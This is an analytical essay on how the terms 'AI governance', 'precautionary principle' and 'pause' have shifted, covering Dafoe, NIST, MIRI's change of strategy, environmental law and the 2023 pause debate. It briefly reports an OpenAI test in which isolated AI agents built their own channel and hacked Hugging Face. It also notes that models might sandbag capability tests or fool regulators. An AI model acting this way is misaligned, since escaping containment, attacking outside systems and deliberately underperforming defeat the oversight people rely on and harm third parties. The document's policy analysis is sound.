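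Dafoe's *AI Governance*, first drafted in July 2017 and issued as version 1.0 in August 2018, gave the field a research agenda. It opens with the prospect of superhuman capabilities "in strategic domains" within decades, and divides the research into the technical landscape, the politics of AI, and what ideal governance would look like. Dafoe's talk for machine learning researchers, *Governing the AI Revolution*, described the governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" to make advanced AI beneficial, so a company's internal rules would hardly count as a solution.

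Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, distinguished two senses of "governance". In the descriptive sense, it is the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. In the normative sense, it is a good set of such processes, usually meaning effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones. Every AI company already has governance in the descriptive sense, even if the chief executive decides everything alone, so a "governance-first" strategy would require nothing new. In the normative sense, the strategy would require good governance, and people disagree about what that is.

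Three years later, Dafoe (2022) used the term even more broadly in *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of an Oxford handbook. He applied it to the norms and institutions that shape AI and also to "the policy and research efforts to make it go well", and argued that the field should have an "expansive ambitious scope". Read literally, this definition includes alignment research, so anyone who ranks governance above alignment is comparing a whole with one of its parts. Dafoe probably didn't intend that, but the contrast could easily puzzle a newcomer who starts from his definition.

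Companies had meanwhile been using "governance" for their own control processes, as in "corporate governance" and "data governance". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied this sense to AI in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. This voluntary framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. "Govern" covers an organisation's own policies, lines of responsibility and culture, and NIST expects most users to set it up before the others. This puts governance first in time, but it has little to do with the politics of superhuman AI. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, similarly sets requirements for a company's "AI management system", and auditors can certify that the company meets them.

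In public law, "governance" means rules that companies must follow. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Between states, the term covers everything from the non-binding recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO adopted in 2021 to treaties that don't yet exist.

| Meaning of "governance" | Who acts | What "governance-first" asks for |
|---|---|---|
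| A field of research | Universities, institutes and their funders | More study of the politics of advanced AI, before it arrives |
| Control processes in a company | Managers | Assigned responsibilities and risk checks before the company uses a system |
| Public law | Legislatures and regulators | Binding rules before companies release or train certain models |
| Agreements between states | Governments | Agreed limits, with a way to verify them, before anyone goes further |

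A bank can do everything in the second row while its supplier trains ever larger models, and a government could sign a strict treaty while the bank has no controls. The company sense of "governance" is older than Dafoe's and came from a different profession, so the word did not drift from his meaning to NIST's. Because the two groups now share the word, a manager who reads that AI experts want "governance first" can reasonably think she has already complied.

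The term "AI strategy" stayed in use after the research field stopped using it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, his newsletter on AI research, summarises a paper by the research institute RAND on the best AI strategy for the United States. Here "strategy" means a state's strategy, and its aims include geopolitical advantage as well as human survival. RAND recommends spending money now to keep the country's options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go. Its plan includes investment in AI safety, expertise in regulation and technology for verifying agreements. Neither "governance-first" nor "alignment-first" would fit this plan, because it doesn't put any of these measures first.

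### The same ranking for different reasons

Sammyboiz gives three reasons for ranking governance above alignment. Much alignment research also makes AI more capable and so brings dangerous systems closer. Outsiders can't study the best models because the companies keep them to themselves. And even if an outside researcher found a safeguard, a company might not adopt it if doing so took time and effort. Sammyboiz recommends joining PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international moratorium on the most capable general-purpose models. The post is about how a community should direct its effort, and is partly careers advice.

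Another forum essay, apparently from 2022, reached a similar conclusion but with different measures in mind. The writer imagined an auditing group, an anonymous tip line for worried employees, and a body through which rival companies could agree not to train stronger models until they had solved certain problems. He said that governance included "real politics", but his examples mostly involved private organisations. Both writers could have called their position "governance-first", though one wants governments to stop the companies and the other mainly wants to help the companies coordinate.

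In the comments on sammyboiz's post, one reader argued that alignment had turned out to be much easier than people expected in 2015, because chatbots at the time of the discussion could reason about the consequences of being shut down but didn't resist it by default. Another reader replied that this still supported the post, since there is less need to work on alignment if it happens anyway. The first commenter answered that the difficulty of alignment affects *which* governance to pursue. If alignment is very hard, the priority is a way to delay AI until researchers have solved it, whereas if it is easy, the priority is to stop rogue actors from misusing AI and to prevent a catastrophic war.

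They could both vote for "governance first" and then disagree about every bill. Their disagreement is about facts, and later events have weakened the optimist's case. *Do not accept*, a campaign site, cites an August 2026 Reuters report on an OpenAI test. The AI agents in the test were supposed to be cut off from each other and from the internet, but they set up their own message board. About 700 of them took part in hacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran their own programs on its machines.

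### Where strategy lists put a moratorium

Sammyboiz counts a pause, a slowdown or a treaty as governance, and calls pausing a "solution to the governance problem". A commenter who strongly agreed with the post distinguished formal governance work from grassroots activism and from attaching a moral stigma to AI research, and thought PauseAI did more of the last two than of "governance" per se. They disagree less than it seems, because the commenter was classifying the group's methods while sammyboiz was classifying the policy it wants. But someone counting how many people favour "governance" over "a pause" would have to decide which of them to follow.

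Lists of overall AI safety strategies generally count a moratorium as governance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, describes four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. A 2024 list has three strategies, which overlap with these scenarios but don't match them one to one.

| Idea | 2024 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| International halt | Global Moratorium | Off Switch and Halt |
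| A state-led race for dominance | Strategic Advantage | US National Project |
| Regulation that favours trustworthy developers | Cooperative Development | No entry of its own |
| Limited regulation, much as now | No entry of its own | Light-Touch |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | None | Threat of Sabotage |
| Defensive acceleration | An example of Cooperative Development | An approach within Light-Touch |

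Defensive acceleration means developing protective technologies faster than dangerous ones. It is a separate strategy in another list, which sorts proposals by their "theory of victory", a term from warfare that here means a final state with negligible risk from AI, plus a plausible way to reach it. The list's other two strategies are a moratorium and an "AI Leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or AI-enhanced agency with the power to keep everyone safe. "I support defensive acceleration" can therefore refer to a whole strategy, an example of international cooperation, or an addition to light regulation, depending on which list the listener knows.

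The lists also differ in how they classify the present. The 2024 list describes Western governments as already adopting policies in line with Cooperative Development, such as reporting requirements and AI safety institutes, and treats that strategy as the default if it can work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* puts today's world under Light-Touch, which it calls "extremely unsafe". Part of the difference arises because Cooperative Development is a broad category that also includes much stronger regulation than anything now in force. The rest is a disagreement about alignment. Under the 2024 list, a moratorium is preferable if alignment is very hard, and cooperation is preferable if it is easier and there is plenty of time. MIRI's team expects loss of control to be the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so its preference for a halt roughly fits the 2024 list's reasoning.

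Even the entry they share, a moratorium, differs in duration and aim. In the 2024 list, it gives time for work on alignment, governance or defences before development continues. In the theory-of-victory list, it keeps AI below a threshold indefinitely and is itself the final state. MIRI's Halt lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that it can go on without catastrophe, possibly after decades of research. A longer halt may need different enforcement. A commenter on the theory-of-victory list thought that controlling data centres might be enough for 10 or 20 years, but that a permanent ban would eventually require controlling personal computers, because better algorithms would let a dangerous model run on one.

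MIRI's team separates the Halt from the Off Switch, the legal and technical machinery that would make a halt possible. Someone who doubts that alignment is hard could still want the Off Switch, for example to keep terrorists from using AI. This distinction makes it easier to see what a supporter has agreed to, which the label "pro-moratorium" alone would hide.

### MIRI's change of position

For years MIRI was the clearest case of an organisation putting alignment research first. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it had adopted a new strategy during 2023. Its policy objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could prevent malicious or careless actors from using them. Communications would support that objective. Research would continue, but probably with lower priority than policy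 or communications.

This was a change of position, not drift, because MIRI still used "alignment" for the technical problem and didn't start applying the word to treaties. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It had also become more hopeful about governments. Officials and the public had responded to arguments about extinction better than MIRI had predicted, and at a US Senate forum in 2023 the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking those present for their p(doom). MIRI still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to work.

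In *robo's Shortform*, the forum user robo (2024) gave a harsher account of the years before, complaining that from 2013 to 2023 people worried about AI had tried to stop others from building dangerous AIs by researching how to build AIs, and that asking governments to ban dangerous AIs was considered gauche. Dafoe's agenda is a counterexample to the claim about the field as a whole. MIRI also had a practical reason not to ask for a ban, since a worldwide agreement had seemed so obviously hard to enforce that a technical solution looked more hopeful.

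The halt MIRI wants is governance-first in time, and MIRI now gives policy a higher priority than research. But alignment is still part of the condition for ending the halt. Neither label describes the sequence that MIRI's two best-known figures, Soares and Yudkowsky, would follow. They think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, but should first enhance human cognition, for example by uploading human minds to computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

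Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who dissented in a footnote to the announcement, thought MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term was still research. But she wanted much of that research to support regulation, for instance by working out safety standards, and to persuade scientific advisers and decision makers at AI companies. Both sides wanted to influence governance and disagreed about how, so it would be misleading to call this a dispute between "alignment-first" and "governance-first".

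MIRI had changed strategy several times before this shift. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. From about 2006 it concentrated on building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking, and from 2013 on theoretical alignment research. In 2017 it began a more engineering-heavy programme, which Soares said in 2020 had "largely failed". The phrase "MIRI's strategy" is therefore ambiguous without a date.

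MIRI's later summaries simplify its changes of strategy. The January announcement said that policy and communications would "likely" have a higher priority than research, but MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called them the "new top priority". MIRI (2025), an appeal for donations, said that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. That leaves out both the early attempt to build it quickly and the years of community building. The announcements made at the time are therefore better sources for tracing changes of position.

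MIRI now has a communications team of roughly seven full-time staff (as of late 2025) and a governance team that mainly looks for ways to halt the development of superintelligence. It still supports a small amount of alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 allocated $3.2 million to outreach, $2.3 million to research and $2.6 million to operations. Most of the governance work falls under "research", so comparing research budgets before and after 2023 would understate how much the organisation has changed.

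In November 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research. This is governance in the sense of treaties between states, though much of the work behind it is technical, such as finding ways to verify how people use AI chips. By June 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), the team had published six more papers, and MIRI had written an op-ed calling for the US government to lead the coordination of a global halt. MIRI had also started a daily news service that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that readers who come for the first three will take more interest in the long-term risks. In October it updated a memo on China's willingness to engage in global AI governance.

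MIRI's latest campaign, which includes the *Do not accept* site, is for people who have never followed the AI safety debate. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) reported plans to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. He doubted that the campaign would persuade newcomers, because neither the film nor the website defined "superintelligence". He guessed that many viewers would confuse the word with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. Another user thought the film was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

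## The precautionary principle: strong and weak versions under one name

The precautionary principle is the idea that people should sometimes act against a possible danger before science has proved that it is real. Governments have written it into environmental laws and treaties since the 1970s. Because they dated and published each wording, its history is easier to follow than that of "alignment" or "governance". By 1998, one text under this name did little more than reject lack of proof as a reason for delay, while another put the burden on companies to prove that their activities were harmless. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) then tried to settle how EU officials should use the principle.

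### Four texts, from the 1970s to 2000

The German name is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word meaning something like foresight or provision for the future. According to von Koller's *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* (2021), West Germany's 1971 environment programme aimed to prevent future damage through precaution and planning, as well as fight existing damage. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) trace the idea to a German tradition of "good household management", in which the state, the economy and individuals manage change together. They add that it justified a good deal of state intervention in everyday life.

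A German federal law of March 1974 on air pollution, noise and industrial safety gave the idea legal form. Its first section, reproduced in *Federal Immissions Control Act Event* by the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, states two purposes: to protect people, nature and property from harmful effects on the environment, and to take precautions against such effects arising at all. The section has no clause about scientific uncertainty, which later became the core of the principle. Sweden's 1969 Environmental Protection Act already had one. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, Swedish authorities could justify a ban without showing that harm would occur, as long as the risk was not too remote.

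The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This wording replaces the German idea of planning ahead with a minimum level of harm, a test of cost-effectiveness and a rule against using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. States are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities", so a poor country may do less than a rich one.

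In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators from North America and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) gives the statement they agreed on. It calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically." It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The group left out Rio's cost-effectiveness test and minimum level of harm, and added human health, a requirement to examine alternatives, and an "open, informed and democratic" process. They wanted companies, communities and individuals, as well as states, to take a precautionary approach "to all human endeavors".

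The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its Communication two years later. Member governments had asked for clear guidelines in 1999, and Agence Europe's *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"* (2000) reports that a large network of environmental groups urged the Commission not to hold the principle back on financial grounds. The Commission still told officials to compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting. Officials could include non-economic considerations, and were to give public health more weight than economic considerations. Any measure should be proportionate and consistent with earlier ones, and should not aim at zero risk.

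The Commission's position on the burden of proof fell between Rio, which did not mention it, and Wingspread, which set a general rule. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already had to show that their products were safe before selling them. Officials could demand the same for other products as a precaution, but only case by case. The EU treaty mentioned the principle only in connection with the environment, but the Commission also applied it to human, animal and plant health.

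### Sandin's four dimensions

In 1999 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin compared 19 formulations of the principle and found a common structure. *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution* (Sandin 2004) restates this structure as a conditional: if people face a threat (1) that is uncertain (2), then some action (3) is obligatory (4). Drafters can specify each of these four dimensions differently.

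The threat dimension covers which harms count and how bad they must be. Uncertainty covers how much evidence people need before they act, which is always less than proof. The action can be anything from a research project to a total ban. The last dimension, which Sandin calls "command", is whether the action is obligatory, recommended or merely allowed. The dimensions vary independently, so even three settings for each would give 81 versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3).

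| Dimension | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment |
| Uncertainty | Anything short of full scientific certainty | Some causes and effects not fully established |
| Action | Cost-effective measures against environmental degradation | Precautionary measures of an unstated kind |
| Command | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing the action | Someone should take the action |

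The two texts are close on uncertainty but differ greatly in the other three rows. Wingspread's sentence on the burden of proof doesn't fit into any row, because the scheme doesn't cover who must act or who must supply evidence. A full comparison would need to include that component.

Suppose a company sells a floor polish containing a fictional chemical, Velsol. In a small study, 6 of 40 cleaners who used the polish developed a rash, compared with 4 of 40 who used another brand. The rashes cleared up within days. Under Wingspread, Velsol raises a threat of harm to human health, so someone should take a precautionary measure despite the weak evidence, perhaps limiting the polish to workers with gloves, and the company must show that Velsol is safe. Rio's sentence doesn't apply, because a passing rash is neither environmental degradation nor serious or irreversible damage, so a government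 could do nothing and still comply with it.

Suppose Velsol might also wipe out a species of river mussel, and a cheap filter would keep Velsol out of the water. Rio now applies, so the government can't cite unsettled science as a reason to put off the filter. It could still refuse on other grounds, for instance because it would rather spend the money on a school.

### Drift, or several versions at once?

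In 1990, two years before Rio, a stronger version of the principle already existed. Ministers at a conference on protecting the North Sea described it as taking action against certain pollutants "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Texts like this one contradict the impression that the principle hardened during the 1990s and softened again in 2000, which a reader might get from comparing only Rio, Wingspread and the Communication.

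Governments also adopted several versions in 1992 alone, as the European Commission shows in an annex. The climate convention resembles Rio but adds a positive recommendation that countries "should take precautionary measures". The version in the convention on biological diversity has no cost-effectiveness test. That September, the countries of the north-east Atlantic agreed in Paris that "preventive measures are to be taken" whenever there are "reasonable grounds for concern" about marine pollution. Many governments were therefore bound at the same time by a weak version for biodiversity and a strong one for the sea.

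People had also tied the burden of proof to the principle before 1998. O'Riordan and Cameron list it among six concepts attached to the principle in the late 1970s and early 1980s. The six also included proportionality, safety margins for ecosystems, and payment for past ecological damage. They note that law and common practice had by no means accepted all six. The Wingspread group took one of these ideas and made it a general rule.

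The best evidence of drift comes from cases where the same institution kept the name but changed its meaning. In 1987 the North Sea ministers said only that a precautionary approach "may require" action before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. In 1990 they promised to "continue to apply the precautionary principle". The word "continue" suggests that nothing had changed, but the ministers were now promising to act, and they required less evidence before doing so. The EU also changed the principle's scope by extending it from the environment to health, though the Commission at least acknowledged that the treaty mentioned only the environment.

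A footnote in *Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) points out a third case. The European Chemical Industry Council, a lobby group, published a position paper in 1995 with a version of the principle that required action. The version in its 1999 paper, like Rio's, only ruled out using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. The council had changed its position, but the change was hard to see because it could say throughout that it supported the precautionary principle.

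There is less agreement about how usage changed across the EU as a whole. The OECD cites the risk researcher Ragnar Löfstedt, who argued in 2004 that the EU's understanding of the principle had moved from "better safe than sorry" towards a reversed burden of proof, and might be moving back towards risk assessment. The OECD thinks later examples make the trend less clear. The record supports the modest conclusion that strong and weak versions existed side by side from at least 1990 and that particular institutions moved between them.

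### What "weak" and "strong" leave out

Writers usually call Rio weak and Wingspread strong, but Ahteensuu, in *Weak and Strong Interpretations of the Precautionary Principle*, shows that they draw the line in at least four ways. Some call a version strong if it can apply without any scientific evidence of a hazard. Others call it strong if it reverses the burden of proof, makes precautions obligatory, or ignores costs. The EU's pesticide rules are strong on the burden of proof, since the maker must supply the evidence. But the Commission's general guidelines also call for scientific evaluation and attention to costs, so the rules are weak by two other tests.

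Ahteensuu considers numbered labels such as "Weak1" and "Strong2" but rejects them, because anyone who has explained which test the number stands for no longer needs the word "weak". Qualifiers in general can be as ambiguous as the label they are meant to clarify. Sandin and colleagues object to "weak" and "strong" for a different reason, which is that the words present a difference in kind as one of degree. They call Rio "argumentative", because it restricts which arguments people may use, and Wingspread "prescriptive", because it sets out what people should do.

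Many legal texts use a different, permissive version. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef during the crisis over BSE, or mad cow disease. It held that EU institutions "may take protective measures" without waiting for the danger to become fully apparent, but it didn't say when they should. This version is stronger than Rio's and weaker than Wingspread's.

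### The charge of vagueness

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the principle has three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. This is close to Sandin's scheme without the command. He complained that defenders filled in the parts in many different ways, and challenged them to produce one version with clearly defined concepts. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, doubted that anyone could. They tried to improve Wingspread's first sentence and concluded that each change that made it more precise also made it less plausible.

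Their main example is the word "threat". If the slightest sign of harm counts as a threat, every risky activity poses one, including using a little weedkiller in a kitchen garden. But if a threat requires real evidence, the principle may not apply when the science is uncertain, which is when people want to use it. They also ask what to do when health and the environment conflict, as might happen with genetically modified crops that feed the hungry but endanger wildlife. And "precautionary measure" could mean giving up the activity, making harm less likely, limiting its extent, or planning to repair it afterwards.

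Turner and Hartzell also complain that the sentence doesn't say who must take precautions or who must pay for them. This complaint arises partly because they consider the sentence without the one that follows it. They rightly say that the first sentence doesn't imply a burden of proof, but they treat that burden as something defenders add, when the Wingspread group had stated it in the next sentence. Part of the complaint still holds, because a duty to supply evidence doesn't settle who must pay for a precaution such as a filter.

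Sandin and colleagues concede that the principle is poorly defined, and that older rules are better off because courts and agencies have spent decades interpreting them. They reply that lawmakers can fix this by specifying the four dimensions. Sweden's chemicals legislation of 1985, for instance, required a "reasonable scientific foundation" before authorities took precautions. That phrase is also open to interpretation, but courts routinely interpret phrases like it.

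This reply works for statutes. A legislature that regulates pesticides can specify which harms count and what tests a company must run, without needing a definition that also suits beef and trawling. The reply is less helpful when the principle is meant as a general guide to "all human endeavors", as it was at Wingspread. A person who tells a public meeting that the precautionary principle requires a ban has not yet given an argument, because the audience doesn't know which version they mean or how they have specified its terms.

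Rio attracts nearly the opposite criticism. Its terms are also undefined, but Turner and Hartzell object that it demands too little, since a polluter who takes no precautions complies with it as long as he doesn't cite scientific uncertainty as his reason. Sandin and colleagues agree that such versions say "little more than that arguments from ignorance should not be used". These versions still rule out one common tactic, which people used in the early 1990s when they argued for delaying limits on greenhouse gases until all the evidence was in.

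### The charge of paralysis

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against the strong version in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thought weak versions were sensible and largely truisms. He argued that the strong version forbids every option, because every option carries some risk. Banning a pesticide may protect wildlife, but it may also cause crops to fail and people to go hungry. If a possible harm is enough to forbid the pesticide, it is also enough to forbid the ban. In his view, people think the principle gives guidance only because they notice some dangers, such as new chemicals, and overlook others, such as hunger.

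The argument needs three premises: that a mere possibility of harm triggers the principle, that the principle then requires avoiding the harm, and that it also applies to precautions and inaction. Manson's "catastrophe principle" includes the first two, since it justifies a remedy whenever a catastrophe is possible, regardless of probability. Manson objected that the remedy might cause a catastrophe too. He compared this objection to a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God in case unbelief leads to eternal suffering. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, there could be a god who punishes people for believing on those grounds.

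The argument that the principle contradicts itself does not apply to Rio, which makes nothing obligatory. Nor does it apply to the beef ruling, which gives a power to act without requiring its use. The Commission required an evaluation of the risk but allowed officials to decide against acting. Wingspread is less clear, because its wording is that people "should" take measures. Whether the argument applies there depends on what "threats of harm" means. It succeeds if the phrase covers any conceivable harm and fails if the phrase requires some evidence, though Turner and Hartzell will then ask how much evidence.

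Sandin and colleagues answered an earlier form of the charge. They imagine a food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that gives each person one chance in 10<sup>19</sup> of developing cancer over a lifetime. If all eight billion people alive today ate it, the expected number of cancers would be less than one billionth. Critics said the principle would still require a ban. Sandin and colleagues call this a misreading, and say they could find no authoritative version that demanded precautions without any evidence of a hazard. They suggest stating what evidence is required and adopting a *de minimis* rule, a cut-off below which regulators ignore a risk. They also say people should apply the principle to the precautions themselves, for example by checking whether a pesticide ban would lead to famine.

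The 1990 North Sea text comes close to the version they could not find, but it concerned substances already known to be poisonous, long-lasting and liable to build up in living things. The ministers lacked proof of a link between emissions and damage, but they had evidence that the substances were hazardous. Extreme readings of the principle were more common in politics. Ahteensuu cites a study of Austrian policy on genetically modified crops, which reports that the responsible minister demanded on television that any risk be excluded. Sweden's fishermen complained that the principle would end all fishing. The version Sunstein criticized therefore did exist in politics, even if few treaties contained it.

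In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limited the principle to cases that meet conditions he adapted from John Rawls. In those cases, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The conditions are that decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, that they care little about gains above the best minimum they can guarantee, and that the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner also required the possible outcomes to be realistic, which excludes the vengeful god. Velsol's rash would not qualify, but the mussel might if losing the species counted as unacceptable and the filter cost little.

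Daniel Steel's answer, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), is a consistency requirement. The version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Suppose a regulator wants to ban a pesticide because one credible study suggests it may cause serious harm. If an equally credible study suggests that the ban may cause a famine, the regulator can't justify the ban at that standard of evidence. They would have to raise the standard or find another measure, such as lower doses. If several measures meet the requirement, Steel prefers the one that costs less. He also thinks that a weak statement like Rio's is useful as a constraint on decision rules, because it excludes any rule that would let uncertainty block action against a serious threat.

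Gardiner and Steel defend narrower principles than the one Sunstein attacked, so these replies don't refute his criticism of it. Sunstein himself proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", close to Gardiner's, for the worst risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore about which version should be called the precautionary principle. People still disagree about whether the narrower principles improve on a careful comparison of costs and benefits. They also disagree about how much evidence is enough, which depends on their values. Sandin and colleagues point out that waiting for full proof is a value judgement too. A regulator who fears missing a poison will require less evidence than a scientist who fears announcing a false discovery.

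The US-European quarrel of the early 2000s involved a similar mismatch. John Graham, who oversaw federal regulation for the White House, told European regulators in 2003 that the US government considered the principle "a mythical concept, perhaps like a unicorn." Morag-Levine (2014), in *The History of Precaution*, examines two large studies of which side was more precautionary. Both measured how early and how strictly each side regulated, which treated the principle as a demand for strict rules. She argues that the disputes over hormones in beef and genetically modified crops were mostly about permission, meaning whether a government may regulate before it has clear proof, and who reviews its decision. Counting strict rules can't settle that question, because a government could have wide powers and seldom use them.

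### What the Commission settled, and what it left open

The Communication was guidance that gave officials a procedure, but it did not change the treaty or bind the courts. Officials must first identify a possible harm and get as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, they may invoke the principle. Measures have no fixed end date. They stay in place while the data are incomplete and the risk seems too high to accept, and officials must review them as new findings arrive. EU legislation has since adopted the principle in many fields, and the Court of Justice recognises it as a general principle of EU law.

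The Commission was less definite about how much evidence was needed to invoke the principle. It told officials to take account of a credible scientific minority, and called the choice of an acceptable risk "eminently political". Critics cited by the OECD complain that the Communication doesn't define the principle, set a minimum level of evidence, or offer a way to handle a precaution that creates a new risk. Luján and Todt (2011), in *Precaution*, nevertheless quote the Commission for one of their two sample definitions. The passage they quote explains when the principle applies but not what it requires people to do, so it is understandable that some call it a definition and others say the Communication lacks one.

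The European Parliament's 2015 study *The precautionary principle* found that groups and jurisdictions still defined the principle differently after the Communication, mainly because they required different degrees of scientific uncertainty before authorities could act. Most experts agreed, however, that the principle doesn't automatically call for a ban or a reversed burden of proof, which matches the Commission's position but not Wingspread's.

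Luján and Todt found the same disagreement over REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals. The Commission saw the law's main purpose as collecting information on toxicity so that authorities could manage the risks. Some researchers accepted that aim but wanted different methods, such as testing chemicals in groups, because testing some 30,000 substances one by one would leave the overall uncertainty high. Others, including many environmentalists, thought the law should replace dangerous substances with safer ones. All three groups could call their approach precautionary, and the Communication did not settle what the law was for.

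## "Pause": one word for several proposals, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The institute asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk and many AI researchers. Since then people have used "pause" for a six-week delay at one company and for a worldwide stop that might last decades. In 2025 people also used the related word "moratorium" for a plan to suspend laws about AI rather than AI itself.

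The letter specified more of the six components than most later slogans. It named the actors, the object and a minimum duration, and it called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The institute added that it did not want a pause on AI development in general. But the letter gave no measure of how "powerful" a system was, and no plan in case the protocols weren't ready in time. Its GPT-4 threshold affected only future models in 2023, but a law with the same wording today would cover nearly every leading model in use.

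### The debate week of September 2023

Six months after the letter, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. The participants were forecasters, activists and people who study the long-term future, and all thought AI was dangerous. Scott Alexander reviewed their essays that October in *Pause For Thought*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He found that they disagreed about what "pause" meant, and sorted their views into five positions.

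People partly agreed on what a successful pause would need. Governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and either permit or regulate smaller ones. They would enforce the ban at home by tracking high-performance chips, and abroad by refusing to export those chips to countries that did not join.

Alexander's "simple pause" was the letter's own request, a halt of six months or somewhat longer. The organisers could not find anyone to defend it, although many participants had signed the letter. Alexander thinks the letter was a watered-down compromise, which people signed to show support for one or another of the positions it lay between. He had not surveyed the thousands of other signatories, so this is a guess about most of them, but the lack of a defender is good evidence about the participants. The letter was much more precise than a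 statement in favour of "a responsible pause where necessary", so people can evidently sign a fairly exact request while wanting different things from it.

The debaters had several reasons for disliking a simple pause. Most thought it would change nothing, because companies needed more than six months to prepare for training their next big model anyway. If it did delay training, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and companies would then make in one jump the progress they would otherwise have made gradually, with less chance to find faults along the way. The debaters called this "compute overhang" ("compute" means computing power). The most careful companies would also be the most likely to obey, and would lose ground to the careless ones. But researchers would gain six months to work on alignment.

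The "surgical pause" is meant to get more out of that time. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models, so its supporters want the halt to come just before AI becomes dangerous. Its length depends on how far behind the rivals are. If the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years away, Alexander reckons the right length is 1.9999 years. A leading company could do this alone. But nobody may know when dangerous AI is near, or how large the lead is.

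An anonymous researcher at a major AI company made a related case for conditional pauses, which begin when tests show that a model has reached a set level of ability. A company can accept such a rule without believing that its present models are dangerous, and nobody gives up the benefits of AI before there is a reason to. But the rule depends on accurate tests, and a model that deliberately underperforms could avoid triggering it. If the threshold were a model's ability to copy itself onto outside computers, training would continue until some model passed the test, which might never happen, whereas the open letter would stop training immediately. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had already promised something similar, and Anthropic's scaling policy of the same month also had a pause clause.

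A "regulatory pause" would last until governments had set up an agency to examine frontier models, as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Alexander expected such an agency to be overcautious. He wrote that drug approval keeps most medicines safe but lets very few new ones through, so a regulatory pause might come close to a total stop in practice. Matthew Barnett, another participant, feared that any pause could become indefinite, as the ban on above-ground nuclear tests did. He was still willing to consider a licensing system, which is roughly what a regulatory pause would lead to.

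People who wanted a total stop thought an advanced AI could fool regulators, or do harm even while being tested. Alexander doubted that a stop could last more than a few decades, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let people train powerful models on laptops. The fifth position was no pause at all. Nora Belrose defended it by listing ten ways a pause would backfire.

### Manheim's two conclusions

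David Manheim, whose own plan Alexander classed as a regulatory pause, was the most persistent critic of the vocabulary. In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) argued that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little if the policy has no details. He thought nobody could monitor an immediate, temporary pause, let alone enforce it, and that a voluntary six-month halt might even be a smokescreen for companies that carried on as before and released their models slightly later. He wrote that he knew of no concrete pause proposal he could support.

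He then made one, under the name "moratorium". Every country would pass a law at once that took effect in 2025. It would ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to reject applications had reviewed it. The ban on each dangerous type of model would have no end date, but experts could relax it as they became confident that some types were safe.

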